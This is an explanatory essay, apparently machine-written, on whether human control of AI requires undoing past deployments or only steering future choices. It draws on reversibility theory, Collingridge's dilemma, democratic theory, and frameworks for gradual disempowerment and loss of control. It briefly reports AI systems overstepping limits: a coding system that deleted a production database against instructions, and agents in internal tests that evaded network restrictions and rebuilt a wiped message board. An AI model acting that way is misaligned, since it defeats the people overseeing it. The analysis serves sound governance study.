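# Undoing AI-driven change or keeping future choice: what human control requires

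## What it means to undo a change and to keep a choice

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people and their institutions to decide what AI systems do and to correct them when they go wrong. Nearly everyone who writes about AI policy wants to preserve it, but they agree much less on what it consists of. Most of the discussion concerns whether someone can notice a problem and switch a system off in time. By then, people may have used the system for years and arranged their work, budgets and rules around it, and switching it off would not undo those arrangements.

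Two views differ on what human control of AI requires. The Undo requirement is the view that humans control AI only if they can reverse the consequences of past deployments (decisions to put AI systems into use). The Future-choice requirement is the view that humans control AI as long as they can steer what happens from now on. The difference is easy to overlook because the two abilities go together in small matters. Someone who deletes a bad draft, for example, has undone the mistake and can also write whatever comes next. In large matters, a person can have one ability without the other.

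### A health service that wants to change course

A regional health service with a dozen hospitals might hand the reading of its medical scans to an AI system. Its radiologists, the doctors who used to read every image, would then look only at the few that the system flags. Five years later the service might want to change course, perhaps because the system has been missing one kind of tumour or because the supplier has tripled its price. Going back would involve four different jobs.

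Physical reversal means withdrawing, switching off or restoring systems, copies and material things. The health service could do this by the end of the month, mostly by removing the software from its machines and reconnecting the old viewing stations.

Economic reversal means getting the work done again without the AI system, at a bearable cost. Reversal becomes difficult here because many of the radiologists have retired or moved away, training new ones takes years, and the money for their salaries now goes to something else.

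Institutional reversal means taking back the authority people gave to AI and undoing the rules and procedures they built around it. Suppose the hospitals' referral rules treat the system's reading as the official one and require doctors to file a written justification to overrule it. Those rules stay in force after the software is gone, until somebody rewrites them.

Epistemic reversal means recovering the skills, independent judgement and knowledge that AI use has changed. The radiologists who stayed have read few scans on their own for five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on AI risks, includes a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it. This single study gives a reason to think the health service would have lost some skill, but it doesn't show how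 fast that skill would return.

### Changing a rule and undoing its effects

If the service's board votes to end the arrangement, the vote is valid at once, but the service will still not have enough radiologists the next day. This illustrates the difference between revisability and reversibility, which Andrae (2017) draws in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German doctoral thesis on how far one generation may bind the next. Revisability is the possibility of changing a rule or decision later, whether or not anyone can undo its consequences. It is mainly a matter of legal procedure, as when a parliament repeals what an earlier one enacted. Reversibility is the possibility of undoing the consequences themselves.

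Andrae holds that revisability is neither necessary nor sufficient for reversibility. It is easier to see why revisability isn't sufficient, since a repeal can formally succeed without changing anything in the world. The board's vote is an example.

Suppose the service has signed a ten-year software contract that it has no right to cancel. It cannot revise that decision, but if it still has its doctors, it can undo the effects on patients by leaving the software idle and having the doctors read the scans again, while still paying the fees.

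Revisability can also fail on its own. Lawyers call a rule "entrenched" when it is protected against later change, and Andrae's examples include the clauses of the German constitution that no majority may amend. An AI system could in principle acquire an entrenched legal position, though a long-term contract or a treaty is a more likely obstacle than a constitution.

After drawing this distinction, Andrae assumes for simplicity that changing the rules also changes the state of the world. That may be harmless in a study of democratic principle, but with AI it overlooks the difficulty that a rule change alone does not bring back lost skills and staff.

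The legal scholar Amery's *Revisibilität und Reversibilität* also separates the two ideas, and it divides revisability further. In the narrow sense, revisability is the possibility of amending particular laws, and in the wide sense it is a legislature's general capacity to shape policy. A regional parliament that was free to amend every statute on medical scans, but had neither the money nor the people to use that freedom, would have revisability only in the narrow sense. The Future-choice requirement has to include the wide sense if it is to mean much.

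### How far back is back

An option set consists of the outcomes that people can still bring about. Andrae uses the idea to describe the effects of irreversible decisions. If a society can reverse a choice at no cost, its option set stays the same and may later grow as science makes new things possible. If the choice is strictly irreversible, no available action can restore the earlier condition, and the society permanently loses at least some of its options. Nuclear power is the standard example, because a country that closes all its reactors will still have to look after the waste for ten thousand years.

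Under practical irreversibility, a change can be undone, but at a higher cost than anyone will pay. Andrae thinks this kind is more common and more important, and gives currency reforms and the move from planned to market economies as examples. Another example is "lock-in", where enough earlier choices in favour of one option have made it better than its rivals, even if a rival would have been more efficient at the start. The health service faces both kinds of irreversibility. Nobody can bring back a patient who died of an overlooked tumour, but the radiology department can be rebuilt if the region is willing to pay for it.

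A decision can be expensive to undo without being practically irreversible. Demolishing the Palace of the Republic, the East German parliament building in Berlin, cost more than 100 million euros, yet Andrae counts such decisions as reversible. In this account, costs are prohibitive only when they deter a whole society from an alternative it would prefer. Practical irreversibility therefore depends on the people as much as on the technology. For example, two regions could buy the same system, and five years later only the richer one could afford to give it up.

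Undoing a change also requires a baseline to measure it against. The most obvious baseline is the state before deployment, but the health service of five years ago cannot be restored, because its patients have aged and some of its radiologists would have retired even without the system. Another baseline is the service as it would be today if it had never bought the system. This is arguably the fairer comparison, but it is much harder to establish because nobody has observed that service.

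Undoing a change also raises the question of how exact the restoration has to be. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility by function, as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does. On this account, reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and how well something else can replace what was lost. How well a substitute works depends on whether people value the thing itself or its function.

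Andrae makes a similar argument about the old railway station in Stuttgart. Once it is demolished, the original can't be recovered, but a faithful copy would be nearly as good for its users. By this standard, the health service needs scans to be read as well as they used to be, whether or not its former radiologists return.

Compensation makes up for a loss by other means when nobody can restore the earlier condition. Money paid to the family of the patient who died is compensation, but it does not undo the death. The line between a good substitute and a payment is sometimes less clear, and whether a change meets the Undo requirement can depend on where that line is drawn. Almost everything is reversible if generous substitutes count, but if only the original counts, almost nothing is, and it would follow that people have never controlled any technology.

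### The two requirements at full strength

In its strongest form, the Undo requirement holds that control of a technology has to include control over what it has already done. If people deploy a system, find that it was a mistake and cannot reverse it, the deployment goes on governing their lives whatever they now think of it. They may still have plenty of choices, but only among the options the deployment has left them.

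The Future-choice requirement starts from the fact that every decision changes something permanently. A government cannot bring back the soldiers who died in a war, but nobody concludes from this that it has stopped governing. People are in control if they can still choose where to go next and get there, and anything they cannot restore is a loss to mourn or compensate for.

The two requirements can give different verdicts on the health service. Suppose it can no longer rebuild its radiology department at a price it would pay, but it can dismiss the supplier, buy a competing system, or send its scans to doctors in a neighbouring region. It has then lost control of part of its medicine under the Undo requirement, but not, or not yet, under the Future-choice requirement.

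Few authors argue the question in these terms, so attributing the views takes some care. David Collingridge, a theorist of technology, and some theorists of democracy come close to the first view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which comes close to the second.

Sometimes both ideas appear in one text. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on accountability in AI companies, first defines control as belonging to someone who can notice serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system "and reverse it". A few pages later, its fuller definition omits reversal and requires only that identifiable people can prevent, interrupt or constrain an action while that can still alter the outcome. For decisions that no one can reverse, the paper holds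 that meaningful control exists only if someone could have prevented or limited them beforehand.

That position is reasonable, and it is weaker than the Undo requirement. It counts people as in control of a change they can never take back, provided they had a real chance to refuse it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without the takeover featured in many accounts of AI risk, in which one system or several acting together outmanoeuvre people and seize power.

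The argument starts from two reasons these systems serve human interests as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, the systems no longer depend on people in this way, and much of the pressure to look after human interests disappears. Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a company or state that keeps people involved falls behind one that does not. This can happen even if each AI system does just what its owner asked.

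Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean that humans can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Elections might well continue while AI systems advised on laws, drafted them and carried them out. The researchers compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. They argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would also reinforce one another, and that the result could be "effectively irreversible".

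Such citizens would keep what Amery calls revisability in the narrow sense, but what Andrae calls their option set would empty. The word "effectively" suggests that the loss would be irreversible in practice. A law putting human officials back in charge would still be conceivable, but the people who wanted it would lack the means to pass or enforce it. Elsewhere, the paper simply calls the loss "permanent", a stronger claim that needs more support.

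Reasoning about incentives, helped by historical comparison, supports the thesis. The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Heavy delegation to AI is not enough to meet this test. A society's failure to recover by a particular date does not show that it never could.

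The end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe fails both requirements, since people who cannot influence outcomes can neither undo past changes nor steer the future. The requirements differ on when control is lost along the way. Under the Undo requirement, people start to lose control with the first handover they cannot reverse, perhaps one as small as a radiology department. Under the Future-choice requirement, they lose it later, when their next decision no longer has any effect. The later date gives people more room to adopt AI but leaves less time to notice that something is wrong.

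### What definitions of "loss of control" assume

Official definitions of losing control of AI differ over whether the loss must be hard to reverse. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a guide for developers under the EU's AI Act, defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could regain that ability. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The older phrase could cover a situation in which a path exists but nobody has found it yet. The newer one separates extremely costly recovery from impossible recovery, much like the distinction between practical and strict irreversibility.

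Whether a real incident counts as a loss of control can depend on the definition used. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This could count as a loss of control under the EU definition, but it would not under the 2025 report's definition because people regained control easily. Neither classification depends on whether anyone recovered the data.

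To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on AI risk. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which covers both stopping the system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. Three grades came out of this:

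- Deviation is harm that people can contain fairly easily, below a threshold of about 1.4 billion dollars.
- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is damage of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

Persistence is a narrower idea than irreversibility. Stix and colleagues explain it with a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting the harm means stopping the row partway and does not include standing the fallen pieces back up. A disaster that ended within an hour but left permanent damage would therefore not be persistent in this sense. The plot could not reveal such a case because both axes had to use the same economic estimate.

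Their study excludes gradual disempowerment as too uncertain. The 2026 report also limits its main discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, and treats passive loss through over-reliance separately. By contrast, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts gradual disempowerment as an "accidental" loss of control.

Gruetzemacher also applies the 2026 wording to government planning. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, governments can prepare to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. Where it would be impossible, only measures taken before control is lost can help, by making it possible to regain control, even if doing so is still costly. Human-operated shutdown controls on the energy supply are one example.

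In all these definitions, regaining control means being able to direct or stop AI systems again, not undoing what happened in the meantime. If a health service brought its scan-reading system back under proper supervision after five years, it would have regained control, but the tumours missed in those years would still have been missed. So even the definitions that make irreversibility a condition are closer to the Future-choice requirement than they first appear, because they concern people who may be unable to recover their ability to direct what happens next. Gruetzemacher partly joins the two ideas by proposing to judge a recovery by the speed of restoration and by whether it preserves humanity's "strategic optionality". Chin and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to much of the literature discussing loss of control without defining control.

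## The argument that control requires the power to undo

Most official definitions of losing control concern the ability to direct or stop AI systems from now on, so the claim that control must also cover past deployments needs a reason. One reason is that a technology's harms show only after it has spread, as the theorist of technology David Collingridge argued. Another, from democratic theory, is that a minority's acceptance of defeat depends partly on its chance of reversing the result later. A third is that people seem able to control an irreversible decision only before it is made, if at all. Few of these writers had the Undo requirement in mind, and each argument supports something slightly different from it.

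### Collingridge's dilemma

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy reconstructs the argument of two books by Collingridge, *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and *Critical Decision Making* (1982). Croy begins with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that it has such effects or will have them, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge thought the two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

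Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car, and changing it meant changing them too. He called this growing dependence entrenchment.

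Better prediction might seem to be the answer, but Collingridge did not believe in it. He followed Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that any of our beliefs may turn out to be wrong. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, from ignorance, where they cannot even list the outcomes. Collingridge held that people choose new technologies under ignorance, so calculating the expected gain is of no use to them. The argument then runs as follows:

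1. Controlling a technology takes both knowledge of its harms and the power to change it.
2. The important harms show only when the technology is in wide use.
3. No method of prediction will reliably reveal them sooner.
4. People therefore control a technology only if they can still change it after it has spread.

His practical advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. The regional health service's decision to hand its scans to an AI system would fail all three tests. The service took five years to change its mind, some of the damage was fatal, and rebuilding the radiology department would be slow and expensive.

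This standard is stricter than having an off switch, because it covers the damage already done, but it doesn't require a return to an earlier condition. Suppose the service could replace the faulty system with a good one and treat every affected patient in time. By Collingridge's definition, the original purchase would have been fairly easy to correct, even if the old radiology department was permanently gone. He cared about the damage that mistakes do, whatever the baseline, so his standard is close to the Undo requirement but slightly weaker.

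The delay his argument depends on does occur with AI, even among people with full access to the systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Two months is short compared with the history of the car, but the agents acted faster still. After the company wiped the message board they had been using, they built another within days of the tests restarting.

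### Whether correcting and keeping options open are the same

Collingridge also wrote that people who decide under ignorance can follow any of three "equivalent" pieces of advice: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, or keep future options open. If he was right, the power to undo and the power to choose what comes next would be the same, which would end the dispute between the two requirements.

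Collingridge based his reasoning on a controller steering a system through unpredictable surroundings. The controller can adjust a few settings, and each adjustment takes time to work. Such a system is easy to control if the controller can respond to an error quickly and loses little in the meantime. Collingridge took this to be the same as being ready to correct decisions in light of what happens. Keeping alternatives available gives the controller something to change to.

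Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further routes to control that Collingridge treated as equivalent, such as making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and avoiding the drawbacks of large scale. They explain that many small units leave far more options than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. If the health service had tried its AI system in two of its dozen hospitals, for example, a mistake would have harmed fewer patients, the system would have been easy to withdraw, and the other ten hospitals would still have had their radiologists.

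In that example one precaution achieves all three aims, and the equivalence is plausible as advice to somebody who has not yet decided. It is much less plausible as a description of people's situation after they decide. A health service that can switch suppliers but cannot rebuild its radiology department has several options, but it cannot go back. A village whose only choice is whether to open or close a sluice gate can undo its decision every morning, yet it has only two options. These cases show that the equivalence doesn't hold by definition, and a model with numbers can test it more exactly.

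Croy objects to the idea of keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is always practically infinite, so maximising it makes no sense. People want more options that are desirable, but to identify those early they would need the foresight that Collingridge said they lacked. Buying the scan system might have closed off the old way of staffing hospitals and made it possible to screen the whole population for cancer. The health service cannot judge whether that was a good exchange by counting options.

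### What it costs to be able to correct a decision

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy's main objection is that nobody can know early on how much to spend on it. The cost depends on how expensive the technology is to monitor, how much harm its errors do and how long they take to correct. If nobody in 1908 could foresee how cars would affect the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring that effect either. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors, and Collingridge's principle gives no way to decide what share to spend on them.

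Collingridge's partial answer was that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. This seems right. For example, a hospital can find out how many days it would need to reconnect its old viewing stations without knowing which tumours the software will miss.

Croy replies that people build technologies to achieve something, and that flexibility is worth its drawbacks only if the mistakes it guards against are frequent or serious enough. It isn't enough that mistakes will happen, since they might all be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be just as reasonable to proceed less flexibly.

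Croy also doubts that people are as ignorant as Collingridge supposed. The electric car was arguably a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast the car's. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, supports this with forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, because they burn fuel, emit known pollutants or leave known materials as waste. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but they caught up. The article concludes that history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which control is always impossible.

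Catching up in this way works only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime. The article also identifies technologies whose risks remain hard to manage, including those whose risks depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to them, and those with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems closer to both of these than to car exhausts. The objection therefore limits how generally Collingridge's second and third premises apply, but it gives little reason to drop them for AI.

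### The minority that may win next time

A vote binds the people who lost it, and democratic theory has to explain why they should go along with the result. One explanation gives the Undo requirement its political argument:

1. Majority rule requires the losing side to accept decisions it opposed.
2. It can reasonably do so in part because it may become the majority and reverse them.
3. If nobody can undo the consequences, winning later would be worth much less.
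4. An irreversible decision therefore lacks part of what makes majority rule acceptable.

Andrae quotes a 1991 statement of the underlying idea by the political scientist Adam Przeworski: "The essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively." Andrae comments that this claim is substantial only if it covers both the decision and its consequences. Majority rule clearly needs revisability, because if a former minority became the majority and still could not repeal a law, it would have reason to say that majority rule no longer applied. Whether majority rule also needs reversibility is a further question.

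Some theorists require only revisability. The jurist Hofmann, whom Andrae also quotes, held that revisability could sensibly mean only the chance to change course later and make a new decision, which is close to the Future-choice requirement. His position suggests that someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third by arguing that the new majority gets what it was promised if it can govern from then on.

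The second premise is partly a claim about how people behave. In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) asks when outvoted minorities in the European Union will accept a decision and when they will try to leave. He proposes that minorities are less likely to accept a decision if their interests differ sharply from the majority's, if they are concentrated in one territory, or if they expect the decision to be irreversible. The article does not test these hypotheses statistically.

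Its main example of irreversibility is European integration. Politicians tended to treat a vote against further integration as provisional and a vote in favour as final. Vobruba finds this almost absurd, because decisions with such large historical effects are the ones that most need to be reversible. The proposed remedies are qualified majorities, which require more than half the votes, and a right to leave the Union. A country that left could reverse its membership, but not everything that had happened during it.

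Vobruba draws on an earlier German debate, much of it in Guggenberger and Offe's essay collection *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy", 1984). The idea that reversible decisions calm political conflict comes from Christoph Gusy's chapter. Vobruba cites Claus Offe's chapter in connection with nuclear power, which had divided West Germany. Members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, argued over whether demonstrations against the government's nuclear policy were legitimate.

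An outvoted opponent of nuclear power could make two complaints. One is that the plant threatens the lives of people nearby while the majority hardly cares. Vobruba discusses nuclear power as this kind of conflict, in which people's interests differ in strength. The complaint would hold even if engineers could remove the plant overnight, so it doesn't support the Undo requirement.

The other complaint is about the waste. In a passage from his 1984 chapter that Andrae quotes, Offe wrote that it determines the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature. This complaint is the one that supports the Undo requirement, because no later majority can vote the waste away. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of Offe's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe wanted to keep majority rule but modify and supplement it, for example with federal procedures and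 more proportional representation.

Andrae argues that political decisions tend to be more rational if their consequences have to be reversible. "Rational" here covers both how well the means fit the ends and how the decision is discussed, including whether the participants remember that they may be wrong. Andrae also argues that majority decisions are of higher democratic quality if their consequences are reversible.

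Both theses draw on Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey, founders of American pragmatism, who held that people get closer to the truth by trying things out and correcting their errors. Andrae sees democracy as the same sort of experiment and wants each generation to have as wide a range of options as possible for solving its own problems. To show what later generations are owed, Andrae imagines a vote open to everyone affected, including children and people not yet born. Politicians may have reasons to narrow their successors' options. Andrae's examples, taken from the economists Persson and Svensson, include Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Likud governments in Israel.

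However, the theses are comparative. A decision can be less democratic than it could have been and still be democratic, and people can control a process even if it would be better for its results to be reversible. Andrae gives strong reasons to want reversibility, but the Undo requirement is the claim that there is no control without it.

Applying the argument to AI also takes an extra step, because most deployments are not majority decisions. Nobody asked the patients of the health service about the purchase. They may have a stronger complaint than an outvoted minority, but their complaint is that they had no say, and being able to reverse the purchase would only partly answer it.

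### Voters who come too late

*A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy* extends the worry to future citizens, who cannot yet vote. Citizens are usually thought to be protected by their power to dismiss a government that fails them, but future citizens will get this power too late. By the time they can vote, their predecessors will have made critical decisions about oil, water and pollution, many of them impossible to undo. In a democracy, then, the present generation rules the next one as well as itself.

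If that is right, the power to dismiss rulers is not enough for control. This counts against a simple version of the Future-choice requirement, since a generation could inherit free elections along with much that no election can change.

However, the essay proposes trusteeship rather than reversibility. Voters would think of themselves as holding power on behalf of everyone the laws affect, and would have to look after those people's interests as carefully as their own. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has also proposed a kind of trusteeship, to protect later citizens' ability to govern themselves. A trustee may take an irreversible step if it is good for the beneficiaries, as a parent does when consenting to a child's operation.

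### Control before the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that people control an irreversible decision only if somebody could have refused or limited it beforehand. The paper's appendix has a stricter standard, which matches the Undo requirement. It lists fifty older ways of keeping power in check, including the product recall. A carmaker must be able to find every car it sold and take it back, and if it cannot, "you were not in control when you shipped it". Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails for AI, because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once other people have copies.

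The two standards give different results when a company publishes its model weights. Under the recall standard, the company was never in control of the release, whatever checks it carried out. It could have been in control under the paper's main definition, if someone with the authority and information to refuse had considered the decision properly. The paper does not choose between the standards. For systems that act faster than people can respond, it recommends treating the decision to run them as irreversible and running them only if two people approve in advance.

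Nuclear power is some evidence that control beforehand can work. Collingridge saw it as the strongest example of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power's safety record as a success. The article puts the deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 35, with some 4,000 more expected from cancer, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Nobody can undo a meltdown, but engineers made meltdowns rare by building in several layers of protection, at a fairly small number of sites with competent operators.

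These figures cover accidents but not the waste, which was the point of the democratic objection. The engineers also knew what they were trying to prevent. A person with full authority to stop a deployment has no reason to use it if the harm will appear only after years of use, which Collingridge thought was the normal case. He places control late, when people know enough, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues place control over irreversible decisions early, while people can still act. If a decision is irreversible and nobody could have foreseen its harms, people do not control those harms at any point.

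### Whether the requirement favours the status quo

Requiring every decision to be reversible would favour leaving things as they are, because almost every large change has permanent effects that nobody can fully foresee. It would also count against changes people are glad to have made. If an AI system discovers a cure and its developers publish it, nobody can take the knowledge back, but it would be strange to regret this as a loss of control.

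Andrae notes that politicians often want permanence. In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank called the euro irreversible to reassure people. Another example is the 1976 German law that gave employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, which became permanent in practice. Andrae holds that reversibility matters even where a society agrees that the effects of a change are good, since a later generation may see them differently. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the German reform was a mistake or that the people who made it were not in control.

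Refusing a change can also be irreversible. Collingridge himself called time a "powerful closer of options". A region that turns down a good scan-reading system cannot go back ten years later and find the tumours the system would have caught. If the Undo requirement applied only to adopting technology, it would be biased against adoption.

A defender can reply that control requires people to be able to undo a change, but doesn't oblige them to undo it. A country that can leave a treaty can still stay in it for a century. Collingridge's definition also covers only what happens if a decision is mistaken, so nobody would have to reverse a reform that turned out well.

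This removes much of the objection, but not all of it. People have to pay for a way back before they know whether they will need it, which makes good changes more expensive along with bad ones, so Croy's question about how much to spend still applies. Some changes can't be undone at any price. A consistent defender of the argument would have to say that people who publish a cure give up some control and are right to do so. That position is coherent, but it makes control one good among others, which people may sometimes trade away.

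The demand can also be narrowed. Croy accepts that being able to correct mistakes is important and rejects only the idea that every technology must allow it. When people know very little, they have no good reason to put everything into one line of development and should pursue several. Croy proposes that some of these should always be easy to correct.

The health service could have followed this advice by using the AI system in ten hospitals and having radiologists read every scan in the other two. It would have given up some of the savings, and patients in those two hospitals might have had worse care if the system was better than the doctors. In return, it could have compared the system's readings with independent ones, which might have revealed the missed tumours much sooner. It would also have kept some radiologists who could train others.

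Supporters of the Future-choice requirement could accept this arrangement too, because it preserves an option that the service may want later. They would still disagree with supporters of the Undo requirement about the patients whose tumours the system missed in the ten hospitals. Under the Undo requirement, the service was not fully in control of what it had deployed, because nobody can reverse the harm, whereas under the Future-choice requirement it was in control and made a terrible mistake.

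## The argument that continuing choice is enough

Under the Future-choice requirement, a health service can be in control of its scan-reading system even if nobody can help the patients whose tumours the system missed. That standard sounds lenient, so it needs a defence. One defence starts from how little people know about what later citizens will want, another from a general account of what it takes to control anything, and a third from the technologies that earlier generations could not undo.

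### What people can owe to citizens they know nothing about

Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, begins with what he calls presentism, a bias that leads democracies to tend to make laws that favour people alive now over people who come later. Voters prefer benefits that arrive soon, and politicians want results before the next election. Future citizens will have to live under these laws, but widening the right to vote does not help them because they do not exist yet.

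Present citizens could remedy this by providing for later citizens' needs, but they do not know what those needs will be. They cannot be sure that people a century from now will want national parks, or that people further in the future will need renewable fuels. Some writers conclude that distant generations should count for nothing in today's decisions. Thompson replies that the ignorance is only partial, since later citizens will presumably not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Whatever else they want, they will need a way to decide together what to do about it.

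In Thompson's argument, the duty to later citizens comes from the democratic principle that people bound by laws should have a voice in making them. Uncertainty about what those citizens will want doesn't create the duty by itself, since not knowing what a stranger wants doesn't mean owing the stranger anything. But it does determine what to protect, because it rules out detailed plans for their welfare and leaves their capacity to make their own collective decisions, the one thing they could use whatever they turned out to want.

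Thompson calls this duty democratic trusteeship. The present generation holds the democratic process in trust and should try to ensure that later citizens have "competent control over their collective decision making". A majority is competent if it can form a reasonably settled and well-informed judgement, which requires social and political institutions strong enough to support at least a minimal democracy. Thompson does not want to maximise popular control, because that would forbid earlier majorities to place any limits on later ones, including limits the later ones would welcome.

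Trusteeship also avoids what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A policy with large effects changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. People living two centuries later could hardly complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. A duty to keep a process going does not depend on who those people turn out to be. The Undo requirement faces a related difficulty over long periods. Someone born after a deployment has no pre-deployment life to return to, so the baseline would have to be the lives of earlier people.

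Thompson still worries about irreversible harm. Later citizens may try to change the laws they inherit and find it futile because their predecessors have used up the resources or let the necessary institutions decay. He rejects the idea that later generations can look after themselves because they will be richer and better informed. Better technology might help them cope with a ruined atmosphere, but that doesn't mean they should accept it as fair compensation. Institutions can be just as hard to repair. Democracies rely on informal customs that take a long time to develop, and once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, it may be impossible to restore.

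Thompson treats trusteeship as a supplement to principles of justice, so a generation could wrong its successors without taking away their control. The Future-choice requirement depends on this distinction between wronging successors and removing their control. Thompson wrote about democracy in general and did not apply the idea to AI.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues approach control from engineering and management. In their full definition, people are in control if they can choose goals they have a realistic chance of reaching, and can then reach them reliably. The result must also depend on what they do, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner was not in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

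Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they care about, such as a steady supply of food, whereas most discussions of losing control are about whether people can restrain an AI system. People could lose that ability without any AI system gaining it, for instance if a faulty system disrupted deliveries. They could also keep it without directing every system they rely on, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep.

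Being in control has four conditions. The first is that people must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or choose another destination. Each change gives up a smaller goal to save the holiday, which the tourist might lose by insisting on the original road.

The second condition is a working control loop, in which people repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The health service would need to find out how many tumours its software misses, decide whether that is acceptable and carry out the decision. If its only information about errors came from the software itself, the loop would fail at the sensing stage, however good the board's decisions were.

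The third condition is requisite variety, cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances occur. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter but not with a blizzard lacks it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater also fails in the blizzard if its owner has set it to never run at full power. Similarly, a hospital might employ excellent radiologists and still gain little from them if its rules discouraged them from overruling the software.

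The fourth condition is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver may control the truck perfectly. A supplier that earns more by reading scans faster could fail its hospitals in a similar way.

None of these conditions is about undoing anything. The ability to reset goals comes closest, but it concerns what people aim at next. Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which makes it easier to see how it differs from the Undo requirement. Here *g* is a goal and *s* is a system for reaching it, meaning any combination of people, organisations and machines. The function's value is "yes" if *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. People are in control of a goal *g* if they have some system *s* for which *f*(*g*,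 *s*) = yes. They can be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is a step towards the other.

Restoring the conditions that existed before a deployment can count as one more goal, *u*. If people have no system *s* for which *f*(*u*, *s*) = yes, they have lost control under the Undo requirement. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, they have lost control of *u*, but not necessarily of anything else.

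### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Chin and colleagues sort goals into levels, the lowest of which are operational, such as driving a truck along a route. Above these are tactical and strategic goals, and at the top are ideals, which explain why people pursue the rest. When a truck breaks down, its driver loses control at the operational level, but the company can still deliver the goods by sending another truck. If an earthquake stops most of the trucks at once, the company loses control of its deliveries too.

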